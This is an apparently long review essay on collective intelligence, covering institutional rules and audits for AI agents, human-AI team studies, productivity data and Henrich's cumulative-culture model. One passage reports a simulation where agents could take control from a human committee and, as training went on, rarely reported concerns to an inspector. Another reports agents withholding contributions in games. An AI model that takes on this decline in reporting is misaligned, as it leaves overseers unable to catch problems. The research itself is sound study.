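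Han then gave a language model a fixed set of these simulated reports and asked it 60 questions. With an audit rate of 25%, the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 48. The improvement came from which reports the model received, and rewriting the accepted reports as a tidy public record made no detectable difference.

When an audit could not tell a false report from a true one, penalties produced a gain of exactly 0.00 at all four levels tested. This follows from how the simulator works. It applies a penalty only when a violation is detected, so if detection is impossible, the runs with and without penalties are identical. The result is still a useful warning to designers that a severe penalty can look like a safeguard even when nobody can detect the offence.

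It is less clear that language models would respond to audits the same way. In a pilot, Han gave Llama and Mistral models the chance to misreport in 2,400 decisions, and they reported honestly every time, so there was no dishonesty for an audit to reduce.

### When a stronger model makes the rule unnecessary

Han also tested three stronger models on updating a record, using expert credentials and dealing with strategic reports. Without the institution's help, the models had to do its work themselves from the raw material. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from working rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from them in any of the three settings, because it could do the same work unaided.

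Each condition had only ten paired runs. If a rule helped Claude in one case out of five, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no benefit in ten runs. But the overall pattern is plausible, and the more capable models that have appeared since then can probably do without even more of these rules.

A rule is easiest to replace when it reorganises information that the model already has. Chu and Shen tested an agent that needed only one entry from a table of 1,024. When the agent asked for that entry, it answered all 25 questions correctly. When it received the whole table in compressed form, it answered 22 correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 with a limit of 32,768. The extra reasoning made the rule of asking first unnecessary for accuracy, but asking first still took much less computation.

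Learned tools can replace handwritten rules too. For questions that require combining facts from several passages, Han used a rule that followed links between named things such as people and places. The rule found more of the relevant passages than keyword search, but a trained ranking model found even more. Better retrieval didn't clearly improve the answers. When the passages were the same, presenting them in Han's structure produced slightly worse answers than presenting them as an ordered list.

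Stronger reasoning is a poor replacement for a rule that brings in missing evidence. It can help a model recognise what is missing and ask for it, but someone still has to provide the evidence. Rules and reasoning could complement each other, because a capable model can do more with the additional evidence. Showing this would require a harder version of the clue-card puzzle, in which the small model falls short of a perfect score even with complete information.

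Most of Han's strongest results come from artificial puzzles, each designed around one failure. These results show that institutions can fix such failures, but not how often real teams have them. The tests with natural questions used smaller samples, as few as 20 questions per model. Before adding a rule to a working system, designers should therefore check that the problem the rule addresses occurs in that system and that their current model can't already solve it.

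### Two million agents with no duty to reply

MoltBook, the social network that Li and colleagues studied in *Superminds Test*, has no rule requiring its agents to read or answer posts. The researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam there, and 98.4% received no comments. At least one comment was correct for 0.19% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. Of the 35 questions that received comments, 11.4% had at least one comment with the correct answer, and the discussion as a whole reached it on only 8.6%.

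Li and colleagues then tried primary-school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread across several comments. Of 103 posts, 93 received no reply from other agents. The other ten received 12 attempted solutions, of which 11 were correct. In an even simpler task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the sequence correctly.

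The arithmetic results suggest that the agents who replied could combine information from others, and that low participation was the main problem. But the agents chose whether to answer, so those who tried may have been unusually capable. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether requiring agents to reply would have helped. Agents on the open platform EinsteinArena improved one another's arrangements of spheres, which shows that volunteers can build on shared work. Unlike MoltBook, EinsteinArena gave them definite problems and a way to compare solutions.

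### Contributions with and without punishment

Zarov and colleagues used a public-goods game to test whether Avalon-M1-Mini's agents would cooperate when doing so cost them money. Each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot, which benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own money and sharing in what the others give.

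At step 100 of the model's training, the average contribution without punishment was 81% of the money available. It fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered only to 50–53% by the end of training. All versions of the model contributed generously at the start of games, but in 71% of games from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the last round. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

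The model was getting better at team tasks during this period, so greater skill at teamwork did not replace enforcement. The experiment would be more convincing with one of Han's controls, a punishment stage that has no effect on anyone's money. That would show whether the threat mattered or whether the agents simply inferred what the experimenters expected from the mention of punishment.

In a second game, the stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a safe reward and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents increasingly expressed concern that too few others would take the risk, but they did not talk more about self-interest.

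A rule without enforcement also failed in a few simulations of an underwater station whose crew had too little air. Two members had to leave so that the rest could survive. They could draw lots, but the result was not binding. In 2 of 30 runs with the final version of the model, most of those chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

Enforcement usually depends on someone reporting a problem. In another simulation, agents had the opportunity to take control from a human committee. They never did. At step 50, they raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onwards they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reports fell because training never rewarded agents for reporting problems outside their team. They have not tested this, but plan to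 try rewarding such reports.

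## What happens when AI joins people and existing organisations

A doctor may make fewer mistakes reading scans with an AI model than without one, yet the model might do even better alone. Studies of people working with AI therefore need two comparisons. Researchers call it *augmentation* when the pair does better than the person alone, and *strong synergy* when the pair does better than either one alone.

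In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a fairly large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner |
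|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain in creating content could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

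Choosing between your own answer and the AI's is hard when you are worse at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, always picking the right answer when either had it would have given 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so the possible gain over the better of the two was about 14 or 15 points in both tasks. But if half the reviews were fake, random guessing would have scored 50%, so many of people's correct answers on the reviews were probably lucky guesses, and they had little basis for knowing when to overrule the AI.

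Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later paper from the same research group, covers many more studies. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of these also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two working alone. The rest, over 90%, can't show whether keeping the person involved improved the result.

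Both analyses are slightly biased against human-AI pairs because they compare the pairs with whichever partner turned out to score higher, but this is unlikely to explain the large losses where the AI was clearly better.

### Knowing when to overrule the model

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much a person and an AI could gain by working together if they always knew which of them to trust. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind people must answer when overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

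| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Sonnet scored 65.3% and the people 62.5%, but a selector that picked the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored 78.0%. The choice matters only on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one side is right. Always choosing Sonnet gets 15.5 of those 28.2 points, so a selector has to choose correctly more than 55% of the time to score higher than Sonnet alone.

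Using confidence to choose between sources of answers is difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

Seeing Sonnet's answers made people's mistakes more like the model's, so they were less useful as a check on it. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, were about as accurate overall as raters without this help (61.7% versus 62.5%). But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Shi and colleagues caution that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

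Better models also leave less for people to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952. Both studies recruited raters online, and specialists might have corrected more errors.

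People might also learn whom to trust if they found out who had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people had no practice, made about 30 decisions and never learned the correct answers. When the AI explained its advice, pairs that got feedback outperformed the better partner by 0.30, while pairs without feedback did worse than the better partner by 0.31. The idea is promising but not yet firmly established, because only ten of the 74 papers included any feedback, none of them varied it experimentally, and the 0.30 could be due to chance.

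### Two studies in which pairs did better

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people answered reasoning questions alone and in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

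Adding those gains to 55.5% gives roughly 84% for people with GPT-4o and 78% for people with Llama, so each pair did better than either the person or the model alone. The gap between the models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about 6 when they worked with people. Adding a person raised Llama's score by nearly 40 points and GPT-4o's by about 13. People and model quality are therefore substitutes here, whether measured in points or log-odds, even though the pairs show strong synergy.

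The people who were best at the questions still did best with AI, but weaker ones gained more. People also did better with AI if they were good at working out what others know and think, a skill that made no difference when they worked alone. That fits the idea that using a model well involves noticing what it has misunderstood. But a conversation gives the model several chances to answer, and a model that used as many tokens alone might have closed part of the gap. Both models are also old. *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 such conversations, also shows that a model's score alone doesn't predict how well people do with it, but Riedl and Weidmann probably used the same data, so this isn't independent support.

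Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found strong synergy with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. In their game, a player repeatedly orders stock without knowing future demand. A standard algorithm calculates how much to order, and the language model can adjust that figure, for example because it knows that swimwear sells in summer. The 69 participants each played three rounds based on real sales data, with a different arrangement in each. These are the average profits on a standardised scale:

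| | No person | Person makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.376 | 0.466 |
| Algorithm and language model | 0.482 | 0.534 |

The full team earned 11% more than the algorithm and model without a person. People helped most when the model had missed something, such as an order that was never going to arrive. People and the model are substitutes in the strict sense, although Baek and colleagues call them complementary. A person added 0.090 without the model but only 0.052 with it, an interaction of −0.038. Each still added enough to justify keeping both.

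In a third arrangement, participants could only give the model general guidance every four periods. This scored 0.464, no better than leaving the person out. So what the person could decide mattered as much as whether a person was involved.

### A model or a colleague at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* tested AI on real product problems at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. The table shows quality in standard deviations above that of one person working without AI.

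| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also did some of what a colleague from another department would do. Without AI, technical specialists proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it.

A colleague added 0.24 without AI and only 0.02 with it, which again looks like substitution. The interaction is roughly −0.2, but its standard error is about 0.17, so the experiment can't rule out that AI helps individuals and pairs equally. For the best proposals, AI and a colleague may instead add more together than the sum of their separate effects. Pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely than individuals without it to produce a proposal in the top tenth, while AI alone added 1.9 points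 and a colleague alone added 3.7. This pattern could also easily be due to chance.

The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show whether there was strong synergy. This matters because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text in their proposals. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the evaluators. On the other hand, people seemed to contribute judgement. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. AI made the ideas better but didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time.

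### Computers, work organisation and skills

A one-day experiment can't show what happens when a company changes its jobs, training and reporting lines to suit a new technology, but economists have studied this in the case of computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt proposed that computers, decentralised work and skilled employees each make the others more valuable. Computers give staff more information, but this is of little use if managers make every decision. Letting staff make more decisions works badly if they lack the skill to do so.

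Bresnahan and colleagues combined records of computer use at a few hundred large American firms from 1987 to 1994 with a survey from the mid-1990s. The survey asked about self-managing teams, employees' education, and who decided the method and pace of work. They looked for complementarity in two ways.

One was to check which firms bought what. If decentralised work raises the return on computers, firms that already work that way should buy more of them, and the same should hold for each of the other pairs. The other was to check which firms were more productive. In simplified form, for computers C, decentralised organisation W and skills S, the analysis estimates

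log(output) = effects of capital, labour, C, W and S + a(C × W) + b(C × S) + d(W × S).

A positive *a* means that computers add more in decentralised firms. This is a demanding test because output is in logarithms, so the gain has to be larger as a percentage, not just in dollars. Firms tended to have all three together, and the productivity estimates broadly supported the idea that the three work better in combination.

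Nobody assigned computers or teams to firms at random. A firm with excellent managers might buy computers, trust its staff and hire graduates, but be productive because of the managers. The study also measured organisation only once, so it is hard to tell whether firms reorganised before or after they got computers. It is good evidence that the three go together in successful firms, but weaker evidence that a given firm would gain by adding the one it lacks. Even so, it is closer to what a manager needs to know about AI than most experiments with pairs, which keep the organisation fixed.

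### Factories rebuilt around electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power in factories to explain why the benefits of computers were slow to appear. Nineteenth-century factories had one large steam engine that drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Machines had to stand near a shaft, so factories had several floors and heavy frames, and a fault in a shaft could stop every machine it drove.

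The first factories to use electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. That saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the growth in motor capacity.

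Owners were slow to change partly because their old buildings still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. This is the pattern Milgrom and Roberts described, in which one change brings its full benefit only after several others have been made.

Critics doubt that computers followed the same course as electricity. The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1999 that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices ever did, so computers had quickly replaced older calculating machines, while steam and water power survived for decades alongside electricity. Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2002 that computers had contributed at least as much to growth as electricity had at a comparable stage, and much more than steam, so there was less of a delay to explain.

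The parallel is also hard to test, because people who expect AI to transform the economy can explain almost any disappointing result by saying that firms have not reorganised yet. To make the argument testable, they have to name the changes that firms need to make and predict that firms which make them will gain more from AI than the rest. It is unclear how long such changes would take. Software is much easier to rearrange than a factory, but rules about who may approve a loan or sign a prescription could take years to change.

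### People as the bottleneck

However a firm reorganises, someone still has to tell the AI what to do and judge the results. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a simple model of this limit. A task consists of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces. If each of these takes effort in proportion to the size of the task, the total human effort is

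H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms stand for checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better AI lowers the amount in brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable AI cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Of the remaining 0.36, 0.30 was the effort of specifying the novel decisions, which no improvement in accuracy could remove.

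The model depends on five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent, so one general instruction can't settle many of them.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the share of novel ones stays the same as tasks grow.
- Checking requires people to inspect a fixed share of the output. Automatic tests or proof checkers would break this assumption.
- People know what they want, and the goals come from them and not from the AI.
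- The AI doesn't learn during the task. If it did, human effort could grow much more slowly than the task, and Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to fail.

Liang acknowledges that the formula follows almost directly from these assumptions, so its accuracy depends on how realistic they are. The last one looks too strong. Liang points out that agents don't update their weights during a task, but an agent can remember that a client dislikes blue and apply this to the next hundred decisions without new weights.

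Liang cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. Specifying and checking the work may have taken more time than the AI saved. But those tools are now well out of date, and a 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

Liang also concludes that AI will be poor at frontier research because such research is novel. This confuses research that is new to science with work where it is unclear what people want. The Navier–Stokes problem was new to science, but the question left little doubt about what people wanted, and Lean could check the proof. OpenAI's staff guided the effort, but they didn't have to specify a fixed share of the steps. The bottleneck argument is more convincing for work such as product design, where people discover what they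 want by reacting to proposals.

### Why the best team shrinks from 100 to 18

Liang extends the model to n people who each work with AI agents. The time to finish is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn.

The first term is the human work, shared among n people. The second is the cost of coordinating them. The third is the cost of fitting their output together, which rises with τ, the speed at which each person and their agents produce it. Adding people shortens the first term and lengthens the other two, and the time is shortest when

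n = √(cE / (β + γτ)).

For a task of 5,000 decisions without AI, Liang sets c, the human work per decision, to 1, β to 0.5 and γ to 0, so the fastest team has √(5,000 / 0.5) = 100 people. With very capable AI, c falls to 0.1, γ is 0.1 and τ is 10, so the fastest team has √(500 / 1.5) ≈ 18 people. Human work per decision falls by 90%, but the time falls by 45%, from 100 units to 55.

Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them in real teams. Most of the fall in the best team size happens because AI leaves less human work to share out. With coordination costs unchanged, that alone would shrink the best team to 32. Only the further drop to 18 depends on the claim that faster output is harder to fit together.

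The prediction is also for a task of fixed size. With Liang's figures for very capable AI, the best team size would again be 100 if the task were 30 times as large. Companies may well respond to cheaper work by taking on bigger projects, so large teams could survive even if the model is right. To test the model, researchers would have to compare teams with and without AI on projects of similar size, and measure how much time people spend combining one another's work.

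### What the productivity figures can show

If AI is making whole organisations more productive, national statistics should eventually reflect it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (December 8, 2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

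| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Growth has been faster than in the 2010s but is close to the long-run average. The gains are also uneven, and output per hour in manufacturing was 0.1% lower than a year before.

These figures can change a lot after publication. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, not 4.9%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the growth over the year as 2.1%. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity growth for those years without any change in output. Liang cites a 2025 Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about 0.15 points a year, half the size of the latest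 revision to the annual figure. The forecast may be much too low, but even an effect several times as large would be hard to detect in a single year.

Even perfectly accurate productivity figures would not establish why productivity changed. Output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment of any kind, when less productive firms close, or when demand recovers faster than hiring. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run helps anyone work better. Measured productivity can also fall when a firm spends a year retraining staff and redesigning jobs, because those hours count as work but most of the benefit comes later. AI could therefore be useful while measured productivity is flat, or contribute little while measured productivity is rising.

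A national average cannot separate the effect of AI from that of reorganisation, because it combines firms that have changed only their tools, only their organisation, both or neither. Researchers would need to compare those four groups, ideally by having similar branches of one company adopt the tools and the new organisation in a random order.

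## How human groups built up skills no individual could invent

People have been combining tools, rules and shared knowledge since prehistory. A kayak builder copies a design from older builders, perhaps improves it a little, and teaches it to someone else. After enough generations, the design contains more good ideas than any one builder has ever had. Researchers call this *cumulative culture*. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* cites a definition in which it produces behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". By that definition, groups with cumulative culture always achieve more than their members could separately, and the open questions are how large the gain is and what it depends on.

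### What happens when the knowledge is missing

In August 1860, Robert Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Burke, William Wills and two other men nearly reached the north coast, but one died on the way back. The other three got to their depot on Cooper Creek in April 1861, a few hours after the men guarding it had left. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases yield flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo for themselves. They ate large amounts of it but kept getting weaker, and Burke and Wills died around the end of June. John King, the third man, went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

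Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and a lack of this vitamin probably contributed to the deaths. The Yandruwandha prepared nardoo in a way that probably removed much of the enzyme, although they knew nothing about vitamins. The explorers were desperate and had weeks to experiment, but they could not have worked out from the food itself which step they were missing.

In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who knew best how to make the group's more complicated tools. The survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fish spears, so they could no longer hunt caribou effectively or travel by water to meet other groups, and their numbers fell. Nobody managed to make these tools again for about forty years. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and the population recovered, although nobody had become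 more intelligent.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes similar losses on Pacific islands, which the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912. The first people on the Torres Islands must have come in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century their descendants had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were no use for fishing. On the nearby Banks Islands, people lost the skill of making canoes and then slowly relearned it, but their new canoes were cruder. Neither group was short of materials. Henrich concedes that the reports are not detailed enough to favour one explanation over another.

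### Henrich's model of gain and loss

Henrich built a mathematical model to show how a group can lose a useful skill even when everyone tries to learn it from the best person available. Suppose N people try to learn to make nets by copying the most skilled net-maker.

The first step is to find how much better this teacher is than the average person. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually high values. If the curve peaks at skill level m and has spread β, the chance that one person's skill is below x is

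exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)).

The chance that all N people are below x is this expression raised to the power N, which equals

exp(−e^(−(x − m − β ln N)/β)).

This is the same curve moved up by β ln N, so on average the best of N people is β ln N better than the average person.

The second step is to subtract what learners lose in copying. The most common copy falls short of the teacher's skill by α. Copies vary around this level with the same spread β, and because the distribution has a long upper tail, the average copy is 0.577β better than the most common one. The average learner therefore ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher.

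Putting the two steps together, the average skill in the group changes each generation by

β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The group keeps its skill if this is zero or more, which requires at least

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

learners. If α is seven times β, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. Only about one copy in 1,100 is then better than the original. With 616 learners, the best copy is on average exactly as good as the teacher. With fewer, it is on average slightly worse, and the next generation has to start from there.

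The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, for this skill and for one slightly harder to copy.

| Learners | α/β = 7 | α/β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 800 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 40,000 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

The benefit of having more learners is only logarithmic. Having ten times as many adds 2.3β per generation, and having twice as many adds 0.7β. But the benefit recurs every generation, so over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, a group twice as large would gain an extra 28β.

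A real skill would not improve forever, because more advanced techniques are usually harder to copy. Skill should rise until α/β reaches 0.577 + ln N and then stop. A shrinking group should lose its hardest skills first and keep or even improve its simpler ones.

Variation among learners helps in this model, even though most of it is mistakes. If α stays at 7 and β rises from 1 to 1.4, the group needs about 83 learners instead of 616, because unusually good copies become more common.

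### Tasmania's toolkit

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

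The archaeological record suggests that at least some of this gap came from losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Fish bones also disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described Tasmanians as disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But fishing may not be a lost skill, because some of the early fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals.

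Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill gives about 800 learners. By the formula, 800 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.3, while 4,000 could maintain skills up to 8.9. If isolation reduced the number of learners from 4,000 to 800, skills between those two values would slowly decay. But nobody has measured α or β for Tasmanian tools, so the model can't show whether boomerangs, for example, fell in that range.

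A harsh climate does not explain Tasmania's simple toolkit well. The hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego lived ten degrees further south and hunted similar animals, yet they had nets, harpoons, sewn clothing, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They also had at least twice as many people as Tasmania and were in contact with groups to the north. In Henrich's model, doubling the population raises the hardest skill a group can maintain only from 7.3 to 8.0. If he is right, contact with the continent must account for most of the difference in toolkits.

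Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute this account of Tasmania. They note that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. People who could no longer do this could hardly have made the woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces that Tasmanians still made, or learned their songs and dances.

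In a reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, argue that it is a mistake to judge one part of a tool or technique by itself. The loss of bowstrings would not make a bow 10% less effective, because the whole bow would be useless and nobody would have a reason to remember how to make arrows. Bone tools may similarly have been part of making warm clothes. This is possible, but clothes rarely survive for archaeologists to find. Tasmania is good evidence that a small, isolated society had an unusually simple toolkit, and weaker evidence that it had once had a much richer one. (Tasmania also comes near the bottom in the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of separated landmasses.)

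### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also object that real learners do not all copy the most skilled person. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, larger populations are not more skilled. Field studies of small societies often report that people learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich and colleagues respond that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone more skilled. The Aka of central Africa told researchers that their parents had taught them most of their skills, but young men also learned from great elephant hunters. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, and its first users can't have learned about it from their parents.

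Henrich's original paper allows for people copying the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then multiplied by p, so progress or decline is slower, but the threshold population size stays the same. This assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the skill survives only through those who copy the best person, and there have to be 616 of them. The whole population then has to be about 616/p, or roughly 6,200 if one person in ten copies the best. So the critics are right that the link between population size and skill disappears when everyone copies only their parents, but a fairly small amount of selective copying restores it.

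An objection that is harder to answer with the model is that a group that loses its best fishers can make up for it by practising more, trading or eating something else. In an example from Vaesen and colleagues, people whose catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90 may keep using nets, whereas the model, as applied to Tasmania, assumes that they switch to something simpler.

Adrian Bell tried to measure α and β among women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and that the estimates implied the group could lose the technique if its teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it from an old piece in a museum.

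### Comparing many societies

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the link between population and tools by counting the kinds of tool that ten island societies in Oceania used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, those with twice the population tended to have roughly a fifth more kinds of tool, and the relationship holds without Hawaii. Contact with other societies seems to matter too. Four of the five societies in frequent contact with others had more kinds of tool than expected for their population, and four of the five isolated ones had fewer.

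Ten societies are a small sample, and larger populations could also be a result of better fishing tools, which can feed more people. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship among 40 farming and herding groups. The larger groups had more tools, and their tools were more complex.

The results for hunter-gatherers are different. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size, and both concerned societies that produced food. The other six did not support one, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. Even the two positive results might reflect specialisation. Large societies can sustain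 full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, whose extra practice would make the toolkit more complex even if copying worked differently from the model.

Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that one contained no test. They also argue that a census is the wrong measure because the theory is about how many people share information. Bands of hunter-gatherers often learn from their neighbours, so each band may belong to a much larger pool. This explanation is reasonable, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any negative result. To test it, they have to measure contact separately and before looking at the tools, much as Kline and Boyd did.

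The result also depends on how complexity is defined. In the model, a complex skill is one that people find hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead used Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less.

### Group size and contact in the laboratory

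Experiments avoid the problem of counting learners because the researchers decide who sees whom. One of the best-known, published in 2013 by Maxime Derex and colleagues, involved 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely to give up on the net and permanently lose the ability to make it, as Henrich's model would predict.

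Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Such results are open to dispute partly because a group of 16 has more chances than a pair to preserve a skill, even if its members gain nothing from one another. If a pair keeps the net 20% of the time, at least one of eight separate pairs will keep it 83% of the time. The fair comparison for a group of 16 is therefore eight separate pairs.

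Having more people to copy from can be a disadvantage. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw one. That improvement was about the same as the improvement of people who practised alone, so copying didn't help in this experiment. Participants may not have been able to keep several designs in mind. This limit is missing from the model, in which people can find and study the best example without time or effort.

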